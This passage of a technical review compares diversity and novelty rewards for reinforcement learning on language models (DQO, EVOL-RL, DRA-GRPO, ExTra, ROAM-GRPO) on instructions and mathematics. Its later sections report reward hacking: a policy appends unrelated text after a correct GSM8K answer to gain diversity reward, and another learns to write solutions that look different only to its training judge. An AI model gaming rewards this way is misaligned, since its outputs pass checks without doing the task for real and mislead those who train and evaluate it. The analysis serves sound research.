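| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each | 29% |

The determinant produced eleven cities across 100 answers, but three of those cities account for 86 answers and seven appear only once. Most of the drop in repetition came from adding any distance reward, and the rest came from using the determinant.

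Chen and colleagues attribute the dominance of New Orleans and Asheville to the clustering flaw, since two widely separated clusters can have a high average distance. This is probably not the full explanation. Recommendations of two cities in the southern United States are unlikely to have opposite embeddings, and unless their embeddings are nearly opposite, spreading the answers over more cities would raise the average distance further. A better explanation may be that average distance adds little reward for a third or fourth idea, so a modest difference in quality scores can outweigh that reward. Chance may also have played a part, since there was only one set of samples per method.

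Fu and colleagues also compared the two approaches, but without sentence embeddings. They trained agents on simulated household tasks and described each attempt by the types of action the agent used or the locations it visited. Without a diversity reward, the agents succeeded 91.6% of the time. With action types, they succeeded 86.8% of the time under the pairwise reward and 91.6% under the determinant. With locations, they succeeded 90.5% of the time under the pairwise reward and 87.8% under the determinant. Neither reward was consistently better at preserving success. Each increased diversity by its own measure, so the results don't show which produced more variety.

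### Instructions and arithmetic

Chen and colleagues used small models in their main experiments. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to follow instructions from the Dolly dataset, summarise news articles and write short stories from keywords. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The embedder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the usual group size was four and α was 1. Dolly answers could run to 512 tokens, twice the embedder's default limit, so the second half of the longest answers may not have affected the reward.

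A reward model scored quality on every task, including GSM8K. An answer checker would normally be enough for GSM8K, but with one the policy learned to add irrelevant text after a correct answer.

The table gives results for ten answers per prompt. Dolly quality is the reward model's score, and GSM8K quality is the percentage of problems solved. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method that, unlike GRPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO-likelihood gives extra reward to good answers that have low probability under the policy, and GRPO-entropy rewards randomness in word choice.

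| Task and method | Distinct 4-grams | 1 − self-BLEU | Quality, one answer | Quality, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly: PPO | 0.64 | 0.41 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly: GRPO-likelihood | 0.70 | 0.46 | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| Dolly: GRPO-entropy | 0.75 | 0.56 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Dolly: DQO | 0.69 | 0.46 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K: GRPO | 0.32 | 0.09 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K: GRPO-entropy | 0.38 | 0.12 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
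| GSM8K: DQO | 0.42 | 0.14 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

DQO increased variety on both Dolly and GSM8K without a clear loss of quality. On GSM8K, it solved 3.3 percentage points more of the problems in ten attempts than plain GRPO did. GRPO-likelihood did about as well as DQO on Dolly, and GRPO-entropy did about as well on GSM8K, though neither uses an embedder. DQO's advantage over them is that it did well on both tasks. GRPO-likelihood had by far the most varied wording on GSM8K, with a distinct 4-gram score of 0.86, but solved only 80.4% of problems in ten attempts.

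The small gain in single-answer quality on Dolly is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports a score of 6.56 instead of 5.92 for the same DQO configuration, a difference more than twice the gain over PPO.

Larger values of α and k increased variety further. On Dolly, groups of two gave no more variety than PPO, while groups of eight raised the share of distinct 4-grams to 0.79. On GSM8K, a much stronger diversity reward (α = 5) raised that share to 0.62 without reducing accuracy, which was 77.7% for one attempt and 93.3% for ten.

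### Changing the embedder, the kernel and the identity weight

The choice of embedder made little difference. On Dolly, the share of distinct 4-grams was 0.69 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 0.72 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.68 with gte-small. Chen and colleagues also found similar results with e5-base-v2, a relative of the e5 model whose similarities bunch near the top of the scale, but they tested it only on short stories. The share there was about 0.96 with every embedder, which left almost no room for a difference.

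They also replaced the dot product with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−|u − v|²/2). For unit vectors this equals exp(−cosine distance), so opposite embeddings no longer count as duplicates. The results barely changed, which suggests that opposite embeddings were not a problem in these experiments.

The weight on the identity matrix mattered much more. Chen and colleagues replaced det(L + I) with det(L + γI) and lowered γ from 1 to 0.5 and 0.1. With γ = 0.1 and α = 1, Dolly quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44. They explain that a smaller γ puts more emphasis on diversity. The third column below shows the size of this effect, calculated from the formula for dᵢ as α times the difference between the reward for an answer at right angles to the rest of a group of four and the reward for a fourth identical copy.

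| α | γ | Range of the diversity reward | Distinct 4-grams | Quality, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 6.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 6.31 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 6.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.96 | 3.44 |

On Dolly, settings with a similar range gave similar results, so lowering γ acted mostly like raising α. On GSM8K, lowering γ seems to have a further effect. The run with α = 1 and γ = 0.1 had a slightly narrower range than the one with α = 5 and γ = 1, but its wording was more varied (0.79 distinct 4-grams against 0.62) and its accuracy was lower (73.3% against 77.7%).

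One likely reason is that a small γ rewards tiny differences more. With two answers and γ = 1, moving from an exact copy to a cosine distance of 0.05 gets 11% of the available reward. With γ = 0.1, the same change gets 22%. Solutions to an arithmetic problem tend to be near-copies of each other, so a policy can get much of the reward by rewording them.

### Is the added variety in meaning?

Chen and colleagues present DQO as a way to increase semantic diversity, but most of their measures test this only weakly. Distinct n-grams, self-BLEU and self-ROUGE all depend on which words the answers share. In Tevet and Berant's tests, such measures tracked sampling temperature more closely than content. For the same reason, the embedder comparison can't show whether different embedders produced different kinds of semantic variety.

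GPT-4o-mini also compared the models' answers and rated DQO's as more diverse on all four tasks, for example 0.5 against 0.2 on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues interpret this as an improvement in meaning, but the explanations given with the ratings are largely about form. They mention lists, formatting and tone on Dolly, and phrasing and sentence structure on the news summaries.

To check GPT-4o-mini's diversity judgments, people compared four answers from each model on 18 prompts. A score above 0.5 meant they found DQO's set more diverse. The average was 0.66, with DQO ahead on 17 prompts and tied on the other. But the question didn't distinguish different ideas from different wording. Chen and colleagues describe the human scores as highly correlated with GPT-4o-mini's, but the correlation across the 18 pairs of scores they report is only about 0.41. People and GPT-4o-mini mostly agreed on which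 model was more diverse, but agreed much less on which prompts showed the largest difference.

The city experiment is better evidence because naming another city changes the content. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics. They trained models with DQO, had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions by approach, and calculated the average number of distinct approaches in a sample of 16 correct solutions.

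| Training | Approaches, Qwen2.5-3B | Approaches, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |

DQO produced slightly more approaches than GRPO with the smaller model and fewer with the larger one. With the larger model, DQO also solved 31.9% of olympiad problems in one attempt, compared with 37.1% for GRPO. These results are consistent with those on GSM8K, because wording can become more varied while the number of approaches stays the same or falls.

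On stories, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained Llama-3.1-8B with DQO on 3,000 examples as a baseline for their own method. They tried DQO with both PPO and GRPO, and PPO did better overall. They report a halved cosine distance of 0.135 for DQO, only slightly above the standard model's 0.125. The reward therefore doesn't guarantee much distance, even by an embedding-based measure.

### The same bonus from a model's internal states

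Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) developed a closely related reward at about the same time in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. They use vectors from inside the original language model instead of a sentence embedder. For each answer, they average the final-layer vectors over all tokens, compress the result by random projection to 32 numbers (128 for the hardest benchmark), and subtract the group's mean to remove whatever all the answers have in common.

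The bonus for a response with vector h is

hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over the whole group

Unlike A in DQO, Σ includes the response itself, which keeps the bonus between 0 and 1. DQO's leave-one-out step makes its reward almost the same as this bonus, although Tuyls and colleagues contrast their score for individual responses with DQO's determinant of the whole group. Let b be DQO's φᵀ(I + A)⁻¹φ. If both methods used the same vectors and λ = 1, this bonus would be b/(1 + b) and DQO's reward would be log(1 + b). Both increase with b, so they would rank the responses in a group identically. The substantive differences are in the vectors, the centring and the weight of the bonus.

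Tuyls and colleagues first tested the idea without training. For each problem they generated thousands of answers and picked a varied subset to check for correctness. They measured efficiency by how many answers they had to check before finding a correct one. With Qwen2.5-14B, the method improved efficiency by more than 50% on four of five benchmarks, but some weaker models gained nothing or did worse. It also didn't help when they sampled the answers at a high temperature. They suspect this is because incoherent text counts as novel.

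They then added the bonus to GRPO and trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The main measure was pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 samples as the plain GRPO model did with 256. When k was large, the plain GRPO model scored below the original Qwen2.5-7B, while the model trained with the bonus matched or exceeded the original.

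Tuyls and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, but they chose which training checkpoint to evaluate using the same 30 AIME problems they reported results on. This makes the absolute scores less reliable, though it doesn't necessarily favour their method, because they did the same for every method. On this benchmark, a reward for improbable correct answers did slightly better than the new bonus up to 64 samples, and the new bonus did better beyond that. They also found that the original model assigned lower probability to their model's answers than to GRPO's. They take this as evidence of new behaviour, but writing a familiar solution in an unusual way would also lower its probability.

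None of the training baselines used a sentence embedder, so the experiment doesn't establish whether internal states make better vectors than a sentence embedder does. Getting them took an additional pass through the original model, which made each training step on MATH, another set of competition problems, take about 1.37 times as long. Chen and colleagues measured almost no slowdown for DQO, whose embedder is small.

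### Marginal contribution to average distance

A leave-one-out reward can also use mean pairwise distance instead of a determinant. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this version in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* while training a model to rewrite worked solutions. Other models then learned from the rewrites, which were meant to be closer to the learning model's own style so that it would forget less of what it had already learned.

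The policy produces ten rewrites of each solution. A rewrite earns nothing unless its final answer is correct and another language model judges its reasoning to be sound. Those that pass also receive a reward for being likely under the original model and one for diversity. If D is the mean pairwise distance among the passing rewrites, halved to run from 0 to 1, the diversity reward for rewrite i is

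max(0, D − D₋ᵢ)

where D₋ᵢ is the same average without rewrite i. This is less different from ordinary average distance than it looks. With m passing rewrites and aᵢ as rewrite i's average distance from the others,

D − D₋ᵢ = 2(aᵢ − D) / (m − 2), for m greater than 2

Fu and colleagues derive a similar relation and note that the two scores are identical after GRPO's standardisation. Clipping at zero does change the scores, because every rewrite with a below-average distance gets zero, whether it is an exact copy or only slightly repetitive. The rainy-afternoon example, with all three answers passing, illustrates this.

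| Novelty score | A (novel) | B (good book) | C (bread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| DQO | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Clipped marginal contribution | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

DQO gives the two book suggestions nearly the same reward, and the clipped version rewards only the bread. It also has the clustering flaw, because it gives zero to every member of the two opposite pairs of duplicates and of the tetrahedron.

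The reward also shrinks as the group grows. If ten rewrites pass with an average cosine distance of 0.10 and one of them is 0.14 from the others, that rewrite's diversity reward is only 0.005 before weighting. The likelihood reward can vary over much of the range from 0 to 1, so diversity would need a large weight to have a comparable influence.

In an ablation with Llama-3.2-3B, removing the diversity reward lowered the final model's average score from 21.1 to 20.2 on mathematics and from 43.2 to 40.9 on general benchmarks, so the reward seems to help. Wang and colleagues built the training data from one rewrite per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. Any benefit must come from how the reward changed that single rewrite, so the reward probably doesn't help by giving the final model several versions of each solution. The ablation measured benchmark accuracy and did not measure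 how varied the rewrites were.

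## Rewarding different reasoning on mathematics problems

Quality is easier to judge on mathematics problems than on stories because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Designers hope that rewarding novelty will lead to different methods of solution, such as a geometric argument where the policy usually relies on algebra. DQO made the wording of solutions more varied but did not reliably add new approaches, so higher accuracy and new methods need separate evidence.

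Most researchers report pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, and pass@k for a larger k such as 16. Pass@16 can rise without any new methods if the policy makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts. Its pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, is then 28%. If more careful algebra raises the success rate to 5%, pass@16 doubles to 56%, even though the policy still uses one method.

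### Novelty without answer labels

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems without giving them the answers. Their method, EVOL-RL, builds on TTRL, which treats the most common answer among the model's own samples as correct. TTRL usually raises pass@1, but the samples become more alike and pass@16 often falls.

For each problem, the policy writes 64 solutions, and their final answers are put to a vote. Training uses a random 32 of them. Solutions that agree with the winning answer form the majority, and the other valid ones form the minority. Qwen3-Embedding-4B embeds the reasoning text of each solution, and its novelty is

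uᵢ = 1 − (0.5 s̄ᵢ + 0.5 mᵢ)

Here s̄ᵢ is the average cosine similarity to the other solutions on the same side of the vote, and mᵢ is the similarity to the closest solution on either side. The score is therefore half average distance and half nearest-neighbour distance. EVOL-RL then stretches the scores to run from 0 to 1, separately for the majority and the minority:

ũᵢ = (uᵢ − min u) / (max u − min u)

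A majority solution gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.5ũ, a minority solution gets −1 + 0.5ũ, and a response without a valid answer gets −1. Even the most novel minority solution gets a lower reward (−0.5) than the least novel majority solution (0.5).

However, GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so a majority solution can still get a negative advantage if its novelty is low. If ũ averages 0.5 among both the majority and minority solutions, and a share p of the solutions give the majority answer, the average reward is 1.5p − 0.75. Once p exceeds 83%, that average is above 0.5, and training lowers the probability of the least novel majority solutions. On easy problems, EVOL-RL therefore discourages some correct solutions because they resemble the others. As with DDPO's weights, the stretching causes this even when all the solutions are nearly identical.

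EVOL-RL also adds a bonus for randomness in word choice and loosens GRPO's limit on how far one update can raise a response's probability. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the MATH-500 problems without their answers. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Training | MATH-500 pass@1 | AIME24 pass@1 | AIME25 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@16 | AIME24 pass@16 | AIME25 pass@16 |
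|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 89.6 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 79.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 83.2 | 28.0 | 29.9 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty | 79.3 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 88.7 | 27.0 | 34.8 |
| EVOL-RL | 79.8 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 93.8 | 43.2 | 41.9 |
| EVOL-RL with an OpenAI embedder | 79.3 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 93.8 | 39.7 | 40.8 |

The novelty reward accounts for most of the improvement on the competition problems, and a different embedder gives similar results. Novelty mattered less when Zhou and colleagues trained on AIME24 instead. AIME25 pass@16 fell from 42.0 to 37.4 without the novelty reward and to 27.8 without the randomness bonus.

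The balance between the two kinds of distance had little effect. In the MATH-500 runs, AIME24 pass@16 was 41.4 with average similarity alone and 39.8 with similarity to the closest solution alone. The weight on novelty had a much larger effect. Raising the factor that multiplies ũ from 0.5 to 1 lowered AIME24 pass@16 to 35.7. At 1.5, where the majority and minority rewards meet, it was 24.0, lower than with no novelty reward.

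Zhou and colleagues also tested the method with an answer checker instead of the vote. Compared with plain GRPO, the three additions together raised pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME24 and 9.0 points on AIME25, with smaller gains in pass@1.

These strong accuracy results don't show that the policy learned new methods. Between steps 40 and 105 of the MATH-500 run, EVOL-RL's average response grew from 593 tokens to 1,983, while TTRL's shrank from 524 to 488. Longer responses may explain part of the gain on hard problems. Since TTRL lacks all three of EVOL-RL's additions, the comparison doesn't show whether the novelty reward made the responses longer.

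Zhou and colleagues also checked the problems on which the vote chose a wrong answer. Over the same steps, the share of these with at least one correct minority solution rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL and fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL. Over the whole run, EVOL-RL's share barely changed (50.1% to 50.9%), while TTRL's fell from 46.6% to 34.4%. EVOL-RL therefore kept correct answers available, which is useful for later votes, but this share does not measure whether solutions reach the same answer by different routes.

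### Dividing the reward by similarity

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, used known answers and reduced the reward of each response according to its similarity to the rest of its group. If Rᵢ is the original reward, the adjusted reward is

Rᵢ / Σ cos(φᵢ, φⱼ), summing over the whole group, including i itself

The sum that divides each reward is another form of average distance. In a group of G responses, it equals G − (G − 1)nᵢ, where nᵢ is the average distance of response i from the others. Six identical solutions therefore each get one sixth of their original reward. The division also works as a soft correctness gate, because wrong answers start with a reward near zero and gain little from a smaller divisor.

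Suppose all six solutions in a group are correct and each has a reward of 1. Five have similarities of 0.95 to each other, and the sixth has a similarity of 0.80 to each of them. Counting each solution's similarity of 1 to itself, the similarities sum to 5.6 for each of the five and 5.0 for the sixth. Dividing the rewards by these sums gives 0.179 and 0.200. GRPO turns this difference into advantages of −0.45 and +2.24. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives about −0.004 and +0.018.

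Chen and colleagues present the adjustment as a correction for how often the policy produces each type of solution. In principle, dividing by a type's frequency would give common and rare types equal influence. But cosine similarity is a very rough estimate of frequency. In the example, one type of solution is five times as common as the other, but its reward is only 11% lower.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 7,000 problems for 500 steps, with groups of six. The embedder was jina-embeddings-v2-small-en, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens, enough to process each solution in full. The table gives pass@1 on five sets of mathematics problems.

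| Training | AIME24 | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.0 | 86.0 | 72.5 | 32.4 | 53.0 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with the adjustment | 36.7 | 86.2 | 75.0 | 32.4 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 33.3 | 83.4 | 80.0 | 30.5 | 52.1 | 56.0 |
| Dr. GRPO with the adjustment | 36.7 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 30.5 | 53.8 | 58.2 |

The small benchmarks strongly affect the averages. AIME24 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so two more correct answers on AIME24 and one more on AMC23 account for nearly all of the 1.9-point gain over GRPO. With Dr. GRPO, one more correct answer on AIME24 and two more on AMC23 account for most of the gain.

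The adjustment also improved scores in the other experiments, by 0.9 and 0.8 points with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and by 1.5 and 1.6 points with another embedder on the original model. A version based on a log-determinant did about as well as the one based on the similarity sum. The adjustment probably helps a little, but there are no pass@k results to show whether it helps the model solve more problems over repeated attempts.

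Chen and colleagues print pairs of solutions to show the diversity that ordinary rewards miss. One problem asks for the sum of the first 1,234 terms of the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, and so on. Both solutions use the same method. They divide the sequence into blocks, find with the same quadratic equation that 48 blocks fit, and add 2,400 for the blocks to 19 for the ten remaining terms. The second solution also rechecks its arithmetic. Chen and colleagues call the difference a "profound semantic disparity". Their main text describes the first solution as exploratory and the second as systematic, but the figure caption reverses the labels.

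Another pair of solutions is a more convincing example of different reasoning, though even these two share much of their working. The problem asks for the largest remainder when 2015 is divided by a smaller positive integer. One solution tries divisors near half of 2015 and finds that 1008 leaves a remainder of 1007. The other also tries 1008, but then argues that the remainder can be one less than the divisor only if the divisor divides 2016, and that 1008 is the largest such divisor.

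### Adding novelty after normalisation

*ExTra* combines two additions to GRPO. The novelty reward applies only to solutions with a correct final answer:

bᵢ = 1 − max cos(φᵢ, φⱼ)

The maximum is over the other correct solutions in the current group and a memory of earlier correct solutions to the same problem. The second addition, regeneration, handles problems where every solution in the group is wrong. It picks a partial solution that the policy wrote with low uncertainty, and the policy continues from there in a later batch.

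This gate prevents the policy from earning a novelty reward for varied wrong answers. But it checks only the final answer, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number still qualifies, as does a correct solution padded with irrelevant text.

Most systems add novelty to the reward before GRPO standardises it. ExTra standardises the correctness scores first, then adds the novelty reward, with a weight of 1, to the resulting advantage. The next table compares the two orders for two invented groups of six solutions.

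| Group | Solution | Novelty reward | Advantage if added before | Advantage if added after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six correct | Two least novel | 0.02 | −1.22 | +0.02 |
| | Two in between | 0.03 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| | Two most novel | 0.04 | +1.22 | +0.04 |
| Three correct, three wrong | Two similar correct | 0.05 | +0.78 | +1.05 |
| | One different correct | 0.40 | +1.37 | +1.40 |
| | Three wrong | 0 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

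In the mixed group, the order makes little difference. In the all-correct group, adding novelty first turns a difference of 0.02 into an advantage gap of 2.45, while adding it afterwards leaves a gap of 0.02. The gap of 2.45 is larger than the gap of 1.77 between similar correct solutions and wrong ones in the mixed group, so adding novelty first would make training respond more strongly to a tiny difference in embeddings than to the difference between right and wrong.

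The drawback of this protection is that novelty adds very little signal when the solutions in an all-correct group are close together. GRPO provides no signal in these groups, and they are where ExTra needs novelty most. EVOL-RL does the opposite, stretching small differences before GRPO standardises them. Its results show that amplifying differences doesn't necessarily harm accuracy. The argument for ExTra's order of operations is purely algebraic, because its ablations vary the weight and type of novelty but not the order.

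*ExTra* reports these averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| Regeneration only | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Embedding novelty only | 51.1 | 70.6 |
| Regeneration and policy surprise | 49.4 | 67.9 |
| Regeneration and 4-gram novelty | 51.0 | 68.2 |
| Regeneration and embedding novelty | 52.0 | 73.2 |

Embedding novelty helps with or without regeneration. It adds four points to pass@1 and eight to pass@16, while rewarding new four-word sequences adds only three to each. A larger novelty weight can cancel the benefit. With a weight of 5 instead of 1, pass@1 was 41.6 and pass@16 was 60.9. On Nemotron-1.5B, the full method improved pass@1 from 57.9 to 58.9 and pass@16 from 77.2 to 79.8.

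Embeddings may capture different solution paths, as *ExTra* infers from their advantage over 4-grams, but that comparison measures only accuracy. The separate diversity scores, which don't count solution methods, are two measures of wording and a log-determinant computed with MiniLM-L6, from the same embedder family that supplied the reward.

### Does the reward count new methods?

*ExTra* also offers a proof that each unit of novelty reward corresponds to finding a new "correct mode", meaning a new type of correct solution. The proof assumes that similarity is exactly 1 between two solutions of the same type and exactly 0 between two of different types, and that the memory holds one example of every type found so far. A solution of a known type then earns 0, and the first solution of a new type earns 1.

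No sentence embedder produces only zeros and ones, and real similarities are much closer together. Zhou and colleagues had a language model reword 300 solutions to AIME problems while keeping every reasoning step. Under Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a reworded solution had an average similarity of 0.83 to its original, while separate solutions to the same problem had a similarity of 0.68. At those values, a reworded copy would earn a reward of 0.17 and a separate solution 0.32, so two copies that were also 0.17 apart would earn slightly more than one separate solution. ExTra uses a different embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so its exact values will differ.

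Even if the similarities were perfect, the algorithm wouldn't match the proof, because it also compares solutions within the current group. Suppose the memory contains only algebraic solutions, and the next group has four algebraic solutions and two geometric ones, all correct. The policy has found one new type, so the total reward should be 1. But each geometric solution has the other as an identical neighbour, so both earn 0.

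The memory also holds only the six most recent correct solutions to each problem, which is the size of one group. If a group's solutions are all correct and use only algebra, they replace any geometric solutions in the memory, and the next geometric solution earns the full reward again. This may help keep a rare method in use, but it means that the total reward doesn't measure how many distinct methods the model has found.

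The embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, accepts only 256 or 512 tokens, but training solutions could run to 4,096. Unless the code splits the text, the reward for the longest solutions depends only on their first 6% to 13%. A solution that uses the usual method but opens differently could therefore earn more than one whose new method appears after a standard introduction.

### Different methods or reworded copies

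Zhou and colleagues conclude from their rewording test that surface changes move a solution only slightly. But a reworded copy is 0.17 from its original and a separate solution is 0.32 away, so rewording alone produces about half the distance that a separate solution does. The rewording model also wasn't optimized to increase the distance, as a policy under training would be. The test didn't check whether the separate solutions used different methods, so some may have used the same one.

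They also asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to compare pairs of EVOL-RL's solutions to 60 AIME problems. It classified 77% of the pairs with similarities in the top third for their problem as using the same approach, and 91% of those in the bottom third as using different approaches. This is good evidence that large differences in embedding distance tend to reflect differences in reasoning. However, leaving out the middle third makes the test easier. The EVOL-RL model also solves fewer than one in five AIME problems on a single attempt, so many of the pairs must include a wrong solution, which can differ from the other solution without using a second valid method.

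Lee and colleagues tested only correct solutions. For each of 80 pairs of solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, human annotators judged whether the two solutions used the same approach. Two independent labels agreed on 80% of the pairs. Two-word overlap and cosine distance under Qwen3-Embedding-8B each scored some pairs with the same approach as different and some pairs with different approaches as similar. In one example, two solutions that both used the discriminant of a quadratic were farther apart than two that used different methods but similar notation.

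Lee and colleagues identify two reasons embedding distances can fail to separate different approaches. First, correct solutions to the same problem share much of their text, such as the given conditions and the answer format. In the median problem, 61% of the words overlapped, and the distances separated approaches much less well when overlap was high. Second, rewording a solution can change its embedding more than using a different approach does. When only local wording and notation were changed, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, pairs that used the same approach ended up farther apart than unaltered pairs that used different ones.

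They also used mean pairwise distance to predict which of two sets of four solutions contained more approaches. The predictions were good when one set had one approach and the other had two, but much worse for two against three or three against four. Part of this drop is expected, because average distance rises less with each additional approach. But other embedders and other ways of combining the distances gave the same pattern, so averaging isn't the only problem.

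*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence that embeddings can distinguish between solution strategies. Two mathematical annotators labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.82). The researchers removed the final answers and grouped the solutions by their gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct embeddings, using some of the human labels to choose a distance threshold. On separate pairs, the grouping had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84.

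Embeddings can contain useful information about methods, even though raw distance often ranks pairs wrongly. A tuned threshold ignores small differences, which are often rewording, while an ordinary novelty reward gives credit for them. A reward could use such a threshold, but the policy might then learn to reword a solution just enough to cross it.

The most direct evidence that EVOL-RL increases the number of methods comes from a test in which another language model judged whether pairs of correct solutions to AIME24 problems took different approaches. The share that did rose from 11.1% before training to 22.2% after it. Zhou and colleagues call this exploratory, and the samples are very small. They report 25 correct pairs before training and 51 after it, but they judged each pair twice and dropped those with conflicting verdicts. If 11.1% is the share of the remaining pairs, it must be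 one pair out of nine or two out of 18. The comparison is also with the untrained model rather than with EVOL-RL without novelty, so the other two additions could have caused the rise.

### Rewarding methods directly

A language model can also judge methods during training. In *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), a judge sorts a group's solutions by their overall plan, ignoring variable names, algebraic rearrangement and length. Correct solutions with a rare plan get a larger advantage. This directly addresses the problem of rewording, as long as the policy doesn't learn to mislead the judge.

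Lee and colleagues found that it can. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward of 1/√n for each correct solution, where n is the number of solutions that a Qwen model judged to use the same approach. They also tested DIVER, which rewards variety in wording or in equations. GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, counted the different approaches among 16 correct solutions. They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench.

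| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.79 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.88 |
| Judge's count of approaches | 29.7 | 65.0 | 1.43 |

All three diversity rewards improved both accuracy scores, but two of them reduced the number of approaches. Higher pass@k is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned more methods. For the policy trained with the judge's reward, the Qwen judge counted 1.66 approaches and GPT-5.2 counted only 1.43. For the policies trained without that reward, GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge did. The policy trained with the reward had apparently learned to write solutions that looked different to the Qwen judge in particular.

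Variety in methods can still be useful. When Lee and colleagues sampled the same number of solutions but spread them over more approaches, pass@k and majority voting both improved. But training a policy to produce that variety by itself is difficult.

In *ROAM-GRPO*, Duan and Thomson (2026) used a judge to choose training examples rather than to compute a reward. When all eight solutions to a problem are correct, their system shows the policy the start of one of them and asks for "a genuinely different approach". The judge, a larger model, checks the reasoning of each new solution and scores how similar its method is to the original's. The policy then trains on the most different valid solution and on one of its original solutions, so that it doesn't forget the usual method. Any similarity score below 95 out of 100 counts as different, which is a low bar.

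Qwen3.5-2B was trained on 1,000 hard problems from the MATH dataset. At step 6,000, pass@1 on held-out MATH problems was 55.5% with the novelty reward and 69.7% with GRPO. The best pass@16 scores were closer, at 89.8% and 91.0% respectively. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, a version that began with ordinary GRPO and switched to the novelty reward later reached 46.0%, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. It solved 38 problems that GRPO missed and missed 19 that GRPO solved. These results come from the best checkpoints of runs whose scores fluctuated, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

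Claude Opus 5.5 then sorted the solutions by method. Among correct solutions, ROAM-GRPO used 0.25 more methods per problem than GRPO on MATH, and the delayed version used 0.10 more on Omni-MATH. With wrong solutions included, the differences were 0.84 and 0.65, which suggests that most of the additional methods failed. This is still better evidence of new methods than any of the three distance-based systems provides, because an independent judge compared the trained policy with a GRPO baseline and ignored differences in wording.

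Duan and Thomson also measured the distance between correct solutions with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which they instructed to represent the solution strategy and ignore wording, tone and formatting. On MATH, ROAM-GRPO's average distance was about 0.09 to 0.14, roughly twice GRPO's 0.05 to 0.07. This relative increase is much larger than the added quarter of a method would suggest. The instruction didn't remove the effect of wording. On one problem, all of GRPO's solutions and most of ROAM-GRPO's used the same geometric argument, but GRPO's embeddings formed a much tighter cluster, which Duan and Thomson attribute partly to its more uniform phrasing.

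## Irrelevant text added after a correct answer

An answer checker that checks only the final answer doesn't penalise anything else in the response. Chen and colleagues describe an example in an appendix to their paper on DQO, which rewards the volume spanned by a group's embeddings. When they trained on GSM8K with an answer checker instead of a reward model, the policy learned to solve the problem first, which earned the correctness reward. It then filled the rest of the response with unrelated text, which increased the group's diversity.

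In their example, the problem is to find how many coins Gretchen has, given that she has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver coins. The response calculates 40 silver coins and 110 coins in total, with 110 marked as the final answer. It then continues with a multiple-choice question about the units digit of 5¹ + 5² + … + 5²⁰⁰⁵ and the start of a solution.

Training probably made an existing behaviour more common. The policy started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, and base models often continue with a new problem after finishing one. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this occurred.

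### How unrelated endings create distance

Suppose an embedder uses mean pooling, so that a text's embedding is the average of its token vectors. Two responses contain the same solution followed by different endings. Let a be the sum of the solution's token vectors, and e₁ and e₂ the sums for the two endings. The embeddings then point along a + e₁ and a + e₂. If these three sums are at right angles to each other, and each ending's sum is w times as long as the solution's, then

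cosine distance = w² / (1 + w²)

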